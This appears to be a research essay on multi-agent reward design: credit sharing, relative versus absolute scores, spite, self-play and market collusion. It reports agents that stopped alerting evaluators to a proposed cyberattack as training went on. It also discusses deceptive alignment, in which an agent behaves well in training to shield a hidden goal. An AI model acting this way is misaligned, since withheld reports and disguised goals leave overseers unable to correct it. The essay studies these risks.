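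Rewarding every member for the group's result makes it unclear whose work deserves credit. If eight members do good work and the ninth wastes its time, a success reinforces the ninth member's habits as strongly as the others'. When the group fails, good work is discouraged along with bad. These errors average out over enough attempts, but larger groups need more attempts. If each member's results vary by chance, equally and independently, the total for nine members has nine times the variance of one member's result, so detecting the same improvement by one member takes about nine times as many attempts. The Kimi K2.5 report, which describes a model that directs a team of sub-agents, cites unclear credit and instability as reasons for training only the director and freezing the sub-agents.

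Zarov and colleagues show that equal credit can still work. Across 16 benchmarks, the model's average score, including its single-agent mode, rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. On one set of hard mathematical proofs, the finished model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% as an organization. A single agent allowed to write as much text achieved about four fifths of the average gain but took about three times as long. The method needed very large batches of 200 to 900 groups of attempts per update, and Zarov and colleagues don't know whether it would work for hundreds of agents.

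Other methods estimate each agent's contribution by comparing the group's result with what it would have been without that agent. If the group earns 100 with the agent and would have earned 97 without it, the agent's credit is 3. The agent can't change what would have happened in its absence, so subtracting the 97 doesn't bring back a reward for harming others.

Sharing a reward in training did not make the model generally cooperative. Zarov and colleagues tested it at intervals on games it had not trained on:

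- **Public goods.** Agents contributed 81% of their money to a common fund at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half by the end. When they could punish each other, contributions stayed at 94% or more throughout.
- **Stag hunt.** Hunting a stag pays best but fails unless enough agents join in, while hunting a hare pays less and is safe. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. The agents' reasoning dwelt more on the risk that others wouldn't join, and didn't become more openly selfish.
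- **Two rival teams.** The share of tokens that agents spent against the other team fell from 56% to about 2%, then rose to between 10% and 12%. Agents mostly kept the tokens they saved or gave them to their own team. A pool that would have helped both teams never received more than 1%.

The last result distinguishes between harming outsiders less and caring about them more. No matching run used individual rewards, so the changes may have come from the tasks or from training in general.

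In some scenarios, the agents also reported problems to humans less often as training went on, though they kept refusing to take harmful actions. When other agents urged them to join a cyberattack, at least one agent alerted the evaluators in 77% of runs at step 50 and in none by step 186. Zarov and colleagues suggest this happened because training never rewarded reporting to anyone outside the organization, but they didn't test this explanation. In another scenario, about an unsafe product, reporting fell and then mostly recovered.

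A group's return can itself be an absolute or a relative score. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) evolves written rules for two factions of language-model agents. It can select the rules on a faction's own score, on its lead over the other faction or, for one side, on the other's loss. A faction's members have no reason to give up 1 point to make the other faction lose 50 if only their own total counts, but they do if the lead counts, because the attack increases it by 49 points, however well the members treat each other.

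*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the shared reward network. It evolves one set of written rules for a whole society of agents and selects the rules based on social welfare, without instructing the search to favor cooperation. On a scale where 0 means the society collapses, a general instruction to be "helpful, harmless, honest" scored 0.249. Rules that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote with full knowledge of the objective scored 0.332, which still left much room for improvement.

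Welfare-based objectives help much more in some games than in others. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model never succeeded as a team in two games about shared resources, but succeeded often after it was trained on a social objective. Across the wider set of games, however, such training could increase the intended kind of cooperation without increasing team success or welfare. In the bargaining game of Liao and colleagues, rewarding the sum of both players' scores raised that sum by only about 4%, because players trained on their own scores already reached good deals.

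### Selfish newcomers

A group that has learned to cooperate can still be vulnerable to an agent that hasn't. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster may destroy all the players' savings.

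Suppose the chance of disaster is 90% and everyone gives 2 units per round, except for one player who gives nothing in the last round. The pool ends at 118. The free rider has 22 units left and a 10% chance of keeping them, for an expected payoff of 2.2. The others have 20 units each, for an expected payoff of 2. If the free rider had paid, all six would have kept 20. Not paying therefore lowers its expected payoff by 17.8 and that of each other player by 18, which leaves it 0.2 ahead of them. In a population of only these six players, selection by payoff favors the free rider. In a larger population, players in other groups still have their 20 units, and the free rider falls far behind them.

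Huynh and colleagues found this pattern when they measured how five language models did against each other and calculated which one selection would favor. In a population of six, selection favored Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to the others in its group. At a 90% risk, groups of the selected models would reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the model were chosen at random. In a population of 30 with randomly formed groups, selection favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its fair share, at moderate and high risk. Selection switched from Qwen to Gemini at a population of only seven or eight. At low risk, it favored Qwen in both populations.

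In the same games, groups of six Geminis always reached the target, but groups of five Geminis and one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 could still reach the target with one Qwen because they usually contributed more than their share. The drawback of contributing extra is that most models gave less when their partners were generous.

Selecting whole groups can protect cooperation from such newcomers. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Luis Celiktemel and others in which the prompts of language-model agents evolved. Individual selection made the prompts more selfish, while group selection kept them cooperative. But group selection works only if groups differ. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which models 512 users who copy the more successful AI assistants, describes how this depends on the number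 of games. If each agent plays in only a few groups before selection, some will have been in unusually good groups by chance, and selection can act on that difference. If each plays in many random groups, the luck averages out and selection favors whatever earns most against arbitrary opponents. Playing more games therefore makes individual rankings more reliable but removes the differences that can protect cooperators.

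A developer can also teach agents to defend themselves. Piche and colleagues trained language models with Advantage Alignment, a method that makes mutually beneficial actions more likely when the interaction so far has gone well. In the three games where ordinary training had produced greedy play, these models earned higher combined payoffs and resisted exploitation by greedy agents. An agent that only maximizes the sum of payoffs has no such defense, because the sum still rises when a partner takes 10 points and the agent loses 9.

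### When more altruism lowers everyone's payoff

A developer can reward agents partly for the group's total and partly for their own scores. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) shows that putting more weight on the group can leave it worse off, even if all the players are alike and equally altruistic.

One of his examples is a public good that becomes more productive as people give more. Suppose each member of a large population has one unit to give or keep. Giving it takes 1 from the giver and adds 1 + 2*y* to the group's benefit, where *y* is the average contribution. If people put a weight of 0.4 on the group and 0.6 on themselves, giving is worthwhile when 0.4 × (1 + 2*y*) > 0.6, or when *y* is above 0.25. At exactly 0.25, nobody has a reason to change, so this is an equilibrium. If the weight on the group rises to 0.45 and the weight on themselves falls to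 0.55, people care more about each other, but the contribution at this equilibrium falls to 0.11, less than half of what it was.

However, the equilibrium is unstable. If the average drifts slightly above it, everyone wants to give everything, and if it drifts slightly below, everyone wants to give nothing, so learning agents would be unlikely to stay there. The equilibrium is better understood as a tipping point. Greater altruism lowers it, which makes the good outcome easier to reach.

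Milchtaich proves that if altruism rises gradually and equally for everyone, and the equilibrium remains stable throughout, the players' payoffs can only rise or stay the same. A developer can't confirm this stability just by watching training settle down, because it depends on the players' incentives near the equilibrium, not on the path a particular learning process takes. Milchtaich also shows that a population can be stable under the replicator equation even when more altruism makes everyone worse off.

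Even agents that care only about the total can get stuck at a low one. Suppose all agents give 5 in the joint project that pays each agent twice the lowest effort minus their own effort. If one of them gives 6, the lowest effort is still 5, so the total falls by 1. All the agents would gain by moving to 10 together, but none can raise the total alone.

### Two firms and their customers

In all these cases, the objective counts only the agents in the game. A market shows how much that matters. Suppose two firms sell the same good at a profit per unit of 12 − *Q*, where *Q* is their combined output. Each firm chooses its output, *q*, to maximize its own profit, its lead over the other firm, or the two firms' joint profit.

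All three objectives are cases of one formula, in which a firm maximizes its own profit plus *r* times the other's. When both firms do this, each produces 12/(3 + *r*) units. That is 4 units when each maximizes its own profit (*r* = 0), 6 when each maximizes its lead over the other (*r* = −1), and 3 when each maximizes joint profit (*r* = 1). Consumers' gain, the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they pay, is half the square of *Q* here.

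| What each firm maximizes | Output per firm | Price minus cost | Profit per firm | Consumers' gain | Gain to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Lead over the other firm | 6 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Joint profit | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

The firms earn the most when they maximize joint profit and the least when they maximize relative profit, as a critic of relative objectives would expect. Milchtaich's paradox can't arise here, because he proves that in markets of this type altruism never lowers the firms' profits and spite never raises them.

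As in the earlier market with three firms, a firm can earn more than its rival by expanding. Starting from 4 units each, a firm that makes 5 lowers its own profit from 16 to 15 and its rival's from 16 to 12. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) used this kind of behavior to challenge the economist Milton Friedman's conjecture that firms survive as if they maximized profit. The firm that expands is less likely to survive than if it had maximized its profit, but more likely to survive than its rival.

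The firms needn't intend any of this. Vega-Redondo showed in *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (1996) that firms end up at the same competitive output, here 6 units each, if they merely copy the most successful one. Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen reach the same outcome without imitation in *Economic Darwinism* (2006). They replace the least profitable firms with newcomers that have arbitrary strategies, on the grounds that a company doesn't replace a fired manager with a clone of a successful one.

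Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen prove a more general result. Under fairly standard conditions, if each player's activity harms the others, own-payoff play produces too much of it, and selection on relative success produces even more. If the activity helps the others, own-payoff play produces too little of it, and selection produces even less. They conclude that selection leaves the players worse off than own-payoff play does, but they measure welfare by the players' payoffs alone. In the two-firm market, relative-profit play gives consumers 72, more than twice what own-profit play gives them, and the gain to consumers exceeds the loss to the firms. Joint-profit play is a cartel, so a developer who trained pricing agents on their combined profit would be training them to collude.

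Whether a welfare objective improves on a relative one therefore depends on whose welfare the developer counts. Even if the developer includes consumers, the answer also depends on how the developer combines the gains. If the two firms and the consumers count as three parties, relative-profit play has the highest sum, at 72. Own-profit play has the highest Nash product, since 16 × 16 × 32 is 8,192, compared with 5,832 for joint-profit play and zero for relative-profit play. Joint-profit play has the highest minimum, because all three parties get 18. If the developer instead counted the consumers as a hundred people with equal shares, own-profit play would have the highest minimum, at 0.32.

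## What is lost in training signal and playing strength?

Comparing agents with their rivals has benefits unrelated to harm. It gives learners opponents of about their own strength, cancels out luck that affects everybody, and puts different tasks on one scale. In some games, it is also proven to make learning approach a strategy nobody can exploit. A developer who gives up relative objectives needs to know which of these benefits they would lose.

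### What comparison provides

An agent learns most from games that it could either win or lose. If it wins every game, each result is +1 and subtracting the average leaves zero, so there is nothing to reinforce. The same happens if it always loses. The result of an even game carries one bit of information, compared with about 0.08 bits when one side wins 99% of the time. Self-play keeps games even because the opponent improves whenever the learner does.

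In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tracked win rates while training language models on three zero-sum text games: Tic-Tac-Toe, a simplified poker (Kuhn Poker) and a negotiation over resources. Throughout training, the self-play model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against a copy from 16 steps earlier. Another model, trained only against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, won none of its games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. The fixed opponent was too strong at first and exploitable later, and training against it led to smaller gains on reasoning tests than self-play did.

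*MARSHAL* reports a similar contrast. A model that learned Tic-Tac-Toe against a fixed expert scored 88.0 when moving first, while one trained by self-play scored 75.3. In Connect Four, which neither had practiced, the self-play model scored higher, with 30.7 compared with 20.4 for the fixed-opponent model.

This benefit comes from the choice of opponent, so a developer can keep it while rewarding agents for their own points. But in a general-sum game, a copy that learns from its own points may become an easier partner rather than a harder opponent. In the bargaining game of Liao and colleagues, for example, copies mostly learned to close deals with each other.

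Comparing agents on the same map also cancels the luck they share. Suppose an agent's score is the sum of its skill, map luck with a standard deviation of 20 points, and its own luck with a standard deviation of 5. Two agents have skills of 52 and 50. If they play on different maps, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 29 points, and the better agent scores higher only 53% of the time. On the same map, the standard deviation falls to about 7 points and the better agent scores higher 61% of the time. For the 2-point lead to be twice its standard error, the developer needs about 850 pairs of games on different maps but only 50 on the same maps.

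Economists use the same reasoning to explain why firms might pay people by rank. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen set out the theory of rank-order tournaments in 1981, and Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey showed in 1983 when they are worthwhile. A tournament works better than paying each person for their own output if a shared shock, such as a recession that hits all salespeople, is large enough. Without a shared shock, individual pay works better because a tournament makes each person's pay depend on their rivals' luck as well. Lazear later concluded that firms should narrow the gap between prizes when workers can sabotage each other.

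A developer can run two agents separately on the same map, against the same frozen opponents. Comparing their scores still cancels the luck they share, and neither agent can interfere with the other. An employer can't do this with two salespeople, because there is no way to put them through separate copies of the same recession.

Ranks also help when tasks have different scales. Suppose A scores 10 and 500 on two tasks, and B scores 2 and 510. B has the higher total, although A is five times as good on the first task and only 2% worse on the second. Counting wins gives each agent one win, which stops the task with larger scores from dominating but ignores the size of A's lead on the first task. If the developer knows the highest possible scores are 10 and 1,000, dividing each score by its maximum works better. A then averages 0.75 and B about 0.36.

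The guarantee is harder to replace. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is the average result each side can secure whatever the other does. In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero, and a player secures it by choosing each move at random with equal probability. Some learning rules approach such strategies by limiting regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by always using the single strategy that was best in hindsight.

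Suppose the first player has won *w* per game on average, and both players' regret is at most ε per game. Then the first player could have earned at most *w* + ε per game by playing any single strategy against the second player's average play, and no single strategy of the second player would have held the first player's average play below *w* − ε. Neither player can therefore gain more than 2ε by abandoning their average strategy, so the two average strategies form what Zhang and colleagues call a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

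The guarantee covers the average of all the strategies a learner has used, not the newest one, which can keep cycling through rock, paper and scissors. It also does not in general extend to general-sum games or to games with more than two players. A developer could make it apply to a two-player general-sum game by switching to relative scores, but that changes the game, and the guarantee would apply only to the changed version. In the small game that Duersch and colleagues describe, learning from relative scores would leave both players with nothing.

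### What comparison hides

An agent can win 51% of its games against recent copies of itself whether both sides are improving, standing still or getting worse. Researchers in coevolution, which evolves populations against each other, encountered this problem long before current self-play systems existed. In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing current agents against their opponents' ancestors. If current agents can't beat opponents from fifty generations ago, their wins since then did not amount to progress.

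Elo ratings can hide the same failure. Suppose each new version of an agent beats the previous one 60% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. After ten new versions, the leads add up to 704 points, which implies that the newest version would beat the original in 98% of games. But if the strategies form a cycle of three, the third new version is the original again. The summed leads still put it 211 points ahead, which implies that it would win 77% of games against an identical player.

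Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, found circular patterns of this kind when they tracked several versions of self-play in a simple environment. They also describe a way to compare two populations that remains reliable when such cycles occur. Each side picks its best mixture of agents to play against the other, and the measure is the average result. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a population that contains only rock loses to one that also contains paper, and adding more copies of rock doesn't improve its result.

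Language models can also cycle during self-play. *R-Diverse* (2026) examines training systems in which one part writes questions and another answers them. Training often collapses after early gains, partly because the system checks for variety only within the current batch and can return to the same kinds of question in later rounds.

A different failure occurs when one side wins every game. Coevolution researchers call it loss of gradient, and Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack demonstrated it in 2001 with agents that were little more than numbers, where the larger number won. Suppose one population has values from 60 to 70 and the other from 20 to 30. Every member of the weaker population loses every game, so a 30 has the same record as a 20 and is no more likely to be selected. Random mutations can then make the whole population worse without changing any member's record. The stronger population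 has the same problem.

An absolute score would immediately separate the 30 from the 20, but most games don't have one. Developers usually keep the two sides close enough in strength that either can win. For example, AlphaStar's league favors opponents that often beat the learner, but this helps only as long as the learner sometimes wins.

### What absolute scores get wrong

An agent's absolute score depends on which agents it plays with, even though it isn't calculated relative to what they earn. In experiments by Huynh and colleagues, replacing one Gemini agent with a Qwen agent often made the group miss its target, so the remaining Gemini agents' average score would fall even though they hadn't changed. Evolving opponents cause the same problem over time.

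Fixed tests avoid that, but they stop distinguishing models once scores are near the maximum. *MARSHAL* includes scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model started at 94.6%, and after five different kinds of game training it scored between 94.5% and 95.2%, a range too narrow to show which training was better. On the harder AIME competition problems, the same models scored between 33.3% and 43.3%, but each AIME paper has only 15 questions, so a few lucky answers can produce a gap of that size.

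Hernandez and colleagues warn that an agent trained and tested against a small set of fixed opponents may overfit to them and be easy for other opponents to exploit. The model trained only against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite is probably an example.

An agent can also score highly because its partner shares its conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, researchers usually report how well an agent plays with copies of itself. Two copies can share a private code for their hints, and their score doesn't show that an unfamiliar partner wouldn't understand it. The negotiators that Liao and colleagues trained on score difference had a similar problem because their way of listing items worked with a copy but not with people. Testing with unfamiliar partners exposes such codes under both absolute and relative scores.

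### Points and wins in Go

A Go program can maximize either its chance of winning or its expected margin. Suppose one move wins by 1 point 99% of the time and otherwise loses by 1, while another wins by 20 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 5. A program that maximizes its chance of winning should choose the first move, but one that maximizes expected margin should choose the second, which averages 17.5 points instead of 0.98.

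Most Go programs trained by self-play count only wins. KataGo, which Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes, counts both. On a full-sized board, its objective after the first two days of training was:

utility = (+1 for a win or −1 for a loss) + 0.4 × (2/π) × arctan((margin − expected margin) ÷ 19)

The expected margin is the network's forecast at the start of each search. The arctangent flattens out, so points matter most close to the forecast. A guaranteed 10 points above the forecast would add about 0.12 to the program's utility, as much as raising its chance of winning by 6 percentage points. However large the margin, the points term can't add more than 0.4, equivalent to 20 percentage points.

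Since one player's margin is the other's deficit, both parts of this objective are relative, and the choice between them does not affect spite. It could affect playing strength, but Wu does not report a comparison of KataGo with and without the points term. Wu included the term to make the program more useful for analyzing human games and for playing with handicaps.

KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each part of the board. In a related test, Wu trained a version without these predictions. After about two days of training, it had a rating of 1,139 and the full version had 1,329, which means the full version would win about three in four games between them. The version without the predictions would have needed about 1.65 times as much training to catch up.

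Wu's explanation is that a game's result is a single noisy yes or no, whereas an ownership map shows the network which area it misjudged. The network can get this benefit by predicting the margin, without being rewarded for increasing it. In a general-sum game, a developer could likewise have agents predict their rivals' scores to learn about the game, without rewarding them when those scores are low.

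### Does zero-sum self-play teach reasoning?

Some researchers now use competitive games to improve language models at tasks unrelated to games. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, self-play on the three text games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 34.0% to 44.5%. The same model reached only 39.7% after imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model. Two other models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions gained 10.1 and 8.0 points from self-play. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had been trained to do so, gained 2.0 points, and a model already trained to reason gained 1.4. Self-play may therefore bring out habits, such as working through cases one by one, that other training also instills.

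Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, reran the method with its published code on the same 4B model and got a smaller gain, 4.4 points instead of 10.5. The average across the same eight tests rose from 33.1% to 37.5%. Half of the total improvement came from one test, Minerva Math. The score on AIME 2024 didn't change, and the score on AMC 2023 fell from 50% to 45%.

They argue that a reward for winning reinforces any reasoning that wins, including tricks like "King beats Queen" that are useless elsewhere. Their method has GPT-4 rate how abstract a player's reasoning is and scales the signal from the game accordingly. It also adds a reward for reasoning that develops during the game. With both changes, the average reached 43.3%. Scoring part of the performance independently of the opponent thus recovered most of the missing gain, although it also added guidance from a much larger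 model.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what models learn by reading about games from what they learn by competing. The researchers had a language model write 26 new zero-sum games and added the three that Liu and colleagues used. Their models first imitated a larger model playing these games and then improved by self-play. For comparison, other copies imitated the same larger model solving an equal amount of logic, tracking and mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning tests.

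| Model | Before training | After imitating solutions to ordinary problems | After imitating game play | After self-play as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, which added 17.0 points for the smaller Qwen model, while self-play added 2.4. Games were a slightly better source than ordinary problems for three of the models but a worse one for Mistral.

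The last column uses a new method to estimate how well a player should expect to do in each game. With Liu and colleagues' older method, self-play on the same games changed the averages by −0.6 to +1.7 points, and scores often peaked early, then fell well below their starting point. More imitation probably wouldn't have produced the remaining gain, since its benefit leveled off after about 1,000 games. But the last column doesn't show that competing adds more than practicing alone, because Li and colleagues didn't apply reinforcement learning to the ordinary problems, whose answers a program can also check.

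*MARSHAL* compares competitive games with a cooperative one. It trained copies of Qwen3-4B by self-play on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker or Mini Hanabi. In Mini Hanabi, the cooperative game, both players receive the same reward for each card they play correctly. The models then answered seven sets of questions alone, in a debate between two models, and in a cooperative team.

| Training game | Alone | In a debate | In a cooperative team |
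|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn Poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Mini Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The cooperative game helped in every setting. It helped slightly less than the competitive games in debates and at least as much in teams. The differences are small, and the games teach different skills, so the table can't isolate the effect of rivalry. It does show that a model can gain from self-play without an opponent to beat.

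It doesn't seem to need another player either. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7B model that trained only on puzzles, not mathematics, after its initial training, and became able to solve more hard mathematics problems when given many attempts. Reinforcement learning on the puzzles made it better at carrying out long calculations but less likely to abandon an approach that wasn't working. A bonus for unusual reasoning preserved some of that flexibility.

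Nobody seems to have trained models on the same general-sum game under different scoring rules and then tested their reasoning, which would settle the question. The negotiation game would suit this test, because the players value resources differently and a trade can benefit both. If a trade would add 20 to one player's holdings and 30 to the other's, the player gaining 20 should accept it if rewarded for its own gains, but refuse it if rewarded only for finishing ahead. Under either rule, the player would have to work out the values and plan several offers ahead, and those are presumably the skills that carry over to mathematics.

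### Would agents trained without rank pressure lose?

Agents trained on their own points can lose every match against agents trained on relative scores and still earn more points overall. In the game from Duersch and colleagues, two players who both choose the first action earn 4 each, two who both choose the second earn nothing, and in a mixed pair the first action earns 1 and the second earns 2. If five agents have learned the first action from their own points, five have learned the second from relative scores, and all ten play each other once, each agent in the first group earns 21 points and each in the second earns 10.

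| Each agent trained on | Wins | Draws | Losses | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own points | 0 | 4 | 5 | 21 |
| Relative score | 5 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

Agents trained on relative scores take the top five places in a league ranked by wins, but they earn less than half as much as the other agents in a market where earnings depend on points. Developers who worry about competitiveness therefore have to decide what their agents will compete for. A company does not gain much from a trading agent that beats every counterpart but makes little money.

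Agents trained for cooperation can still be weaker in games that have a winner. *MARSHAL* tested its models on three games that none of them had practiced. For Connect Four and Leduc Hold'em (a larger poker game), the two numbers are the scores for moving first and second. Higher scores are better in all three games.

| Training game | Connect Four | Leduc Hold'em | Simple Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
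| Tic-Tac-Toe | 30.7 / 14.9 | 58.4 / 27.7 | 29.8 |
| Kuhn Poker | 27.6 / 12.7 | 63.9 / 62.1 | 29.4 |
| Mini Hanabi | 26.8 / 5.8 | 37.4 / 55.1 | 33.9 |

The model trained on cooperative Hanabi was the weakest at Connect Four, especially when moving second, and the strongest at the harder version of Hanabi. But when it moved second at poker, it scored twice as much as the model trained on Tic-Tac-Toe. How closely the practice game resembles the test seems to matter at least as much as whether the practice was competitive.

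Ordinary training can also produce a capable competitor. Liu and colleagues tested models against Gemini-2.0-Flash in six games, three of them new to the self-play models. The base model won 18.7% of games, and self-play on all three training games raised that to 59.5%. The standard instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without this self-play, and it won more often than the self-play model in the negotiation game (46.2% against 33.2%). However, it had been through far more training of other kinds.

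None of these comparisons changes only the scoring rule and then plays the resulting agents against each other. The failed score-difference run by Liao and colleagues doesn't provide that comparison either, for the reasons given earlier.

An agent can be strong on average and still be exploitable. The peaceful agents in Welfare Diplomacy were easy to exploit, but they had only received instructions and had never trained against an attacker. Training to win doesn't remove the problem either. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports attacks on KataGo, at the time the strongest publicly available Go program, by agents trained to beat it. KataGo had learned from millions of games against itself in a two-player zero-sum game, the setting where theory most favors this kind of training. Its training opponents hadn't looked for the weaknesses that the attackers found.

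Practice against opponents that look for weaknesses seems to help. Adding exploiters made AlphaStar's main agents much stronger, although no agent ever replaced another. This is the best available evidence for a mixed scheme, in which agents face hard opponents but the developer selects them on absolute scores. It is incomplete because AlphaStar rewarded wins in a zero-sum game. In a general-sum game, an exploiter rewarded for its own points would look only for attacks that earn it points, and the main agents would get no practice against attackers that sacrifice points to hurt them.

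A developer could close that gap by rewarding the exploiters for doing damage, while rewarding and selecting the main agents on their own points. The developer would use the exploiters only as training opponents and never release them. Every main agent would face the same attacks from frozen copies of the exploiters, and it would gain nothing by hurting them unless doing so protected its own score.

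No published experiment appears to have measured how much playing strength this scheme keeps. To find out, a developer could train one group of agents this way and another by rank, with equal computing power, and have the groups play each other for points and for wins. The developer could then train a new exploiter against each group for the same number of games and compare how many points each group lost. If the agents selected on their own points did as well as those selected by rank, giving up rank would have sacrificed little playing strength in that game.

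## Does training by rank leave a lasting wish to harm?

A developer may train agents by rank and later use them where nobody ranks them. Agents that learned to attack only when it improves their result should then stop attacking, but agents that learned to want others to lose may continue. Macé and colleagues count only this wish for others to lose as spite, including conditional forms such as a wish for revenge or for harm to one particular group. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motive" to mean a high-level feature of a model that guides its behavior across many environments, so a motive in this sense doesn't require feelings.

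### From incentive to motive

Training rewards agents for what they do, whatever their reasons. If attacks always raise an agent's rank, an agent that works out the benefit of each attack scores the same as one that wants its rivals to do badly. The wish may also be easier to learn, because an agent can act on it without knowing the ranking rule or the current standings.

Training could correct this by including games in which attacking doesn't help the attacker, but the correction may be weak. Suppose agents learn from relative scores, half their games have 5 players and half have 100, and each agent can fire the Cleanup beam once per game. A shot raises the shooter's relative score by 11.5 points in the small games and lowers it by 0.49 in the large ones. An agent that always shoots gains 5.50 points per game on average, compared with nothing for one that never shoots. An agent that shoots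 only in small games gains 5.75, so learning to tell the two kinds of game apart adds only 0.25 points per game.

A wish to harm could also spread because it tends to accompany success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply an equation from evolutionary biology to the training of language models. George Price, who had discussed spite with Hamilton, developed it to track how a trait's average changes between generations. For traits that can be read off a model's output, it becomes:

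change in the trait's average = covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each output's probability

Suppose 20% of an agent's games contain hostile reasoning, and those games tend to have better results. If an update makes them 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.95 times as likely, the hostile share rises to 24%, even if the hostility did not cause the better results.

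Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a simple simulated learner with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A trait that the reward ignored became more common when it accompanied good actions and less common with bad ones. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, rewarding only correct answers. The equation closely tracked how much a wrong suggestion influenced the model. But the equation follows from the definitions, so the close match mainly shows that researchers can estimate its terms from samples. To predict whether hostility will spread under rank-based training, they would still have to measure whether hostile games do better.

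Human motives are a partial precedent. Macé and colleagues note that people rarely have a general wish to harm others, but that a wish to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere. That wish probably evolved because it deterred wrongdoing, yet people take revenge even on partners they know they won't meet again, and how they punish depends more on the offense than on the punishment's likely effect on future behavior. This suggests that competition can leave a motive that outlasts its usefulness, though in this case the motive depends on someone having done wrong.

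Training on an absolute score could also leave a lasting wish to harm. Suppose two agents learn to cooperate because each would answer a single betrayal by punishing the other forever. Once both cooperate, neither punishes, so training never corrects the threat, even though it is excessive. Macé and colleagues add that simple motives may have an advantage, and wanting to punish may be simpler than calculating when punishment is useful.

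### When would a change of objective help?

Macé and colleagues consider two accounts of how training shapes a system's goals when developers have failed to give it the ones they intended. They take both accounts from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger.

In the first account, an agent begins with a loose collection of motives that help it score well, and these later settle into a fairly coherent goal. By then the agent understands its training and works out that scoring well will protect that goal until it can act outside training. If "harm rivals" was among the early motives, it may become part of the goal. To prevent this, a developer would have to introduce an absolute objective before the goal forms. Switching afterward might stop the attacks but leave the wish to harm rivals.

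In this account, the change helps only if developers can predict which motives a training method will produce and how those motives will combine into a goal. Macé and colleagues would give up on this approach if either prediction proved impossible. That could happen, for example, if networks trained at length in games that mix cooperation and conflict never learned motives that depend on whether others get what they want.

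Some recent theoretical work suggests that a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines this effect, including cases in which traits that are already common gain most. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space* argues that reward can only act on motives that the model tries out. Similarly, in the simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that no action displayed could not spread. A simple game-playing agent may never develop anything like a wish to harm, but a language model may start with such a wish available because it was trained on a great deal of text about rivalry and revenge.

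Motives may also outlast the model that first learned them. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes experiments in which a student model picked up a teacher model's intentions even after researchers had removed every case of the teacher acting on them. Population-based training makes it even easier for agents to inherit motives, because they copy whole networks.

In the second account, the result depends only on which behavior scores best and which kinds of solution the network tends to find, not on the order of events. A late switch to absolute scores could then work as well as an early one, but only if the network doesn't tend toward deceptive alignment, in which an agent pursues some other goal and behaves well in training so that nobody changes that goal. Whatever goal the network learns must also carry over to new situations in the way the developer expects.

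If an agent did adopt a relative score as its own goal, the weight of 1/(*N* − 1) on each rival's points would determine how spiteful it became. An agent trained in groups of 5 would weigh a rival's loss a quarter as much as its own gain, so in a new setting it would give up 1 point to destroy more than 4 of a rival's. For an agent trained in groups of 30, the attack would have to destroy more than 29. Smaller training groups would then produce a stronger wish to harm as well as more attacks, and an experimenter could measure that wish by varying how many points an attack destroys.

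### What else the agent might learn

Spite is one of several things that could cause the same attacks in training. The agent may have learned a habit specific to one game. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. An agent in Cleanup might similarly learn to fire at anything that moves without learning anything about rivals.

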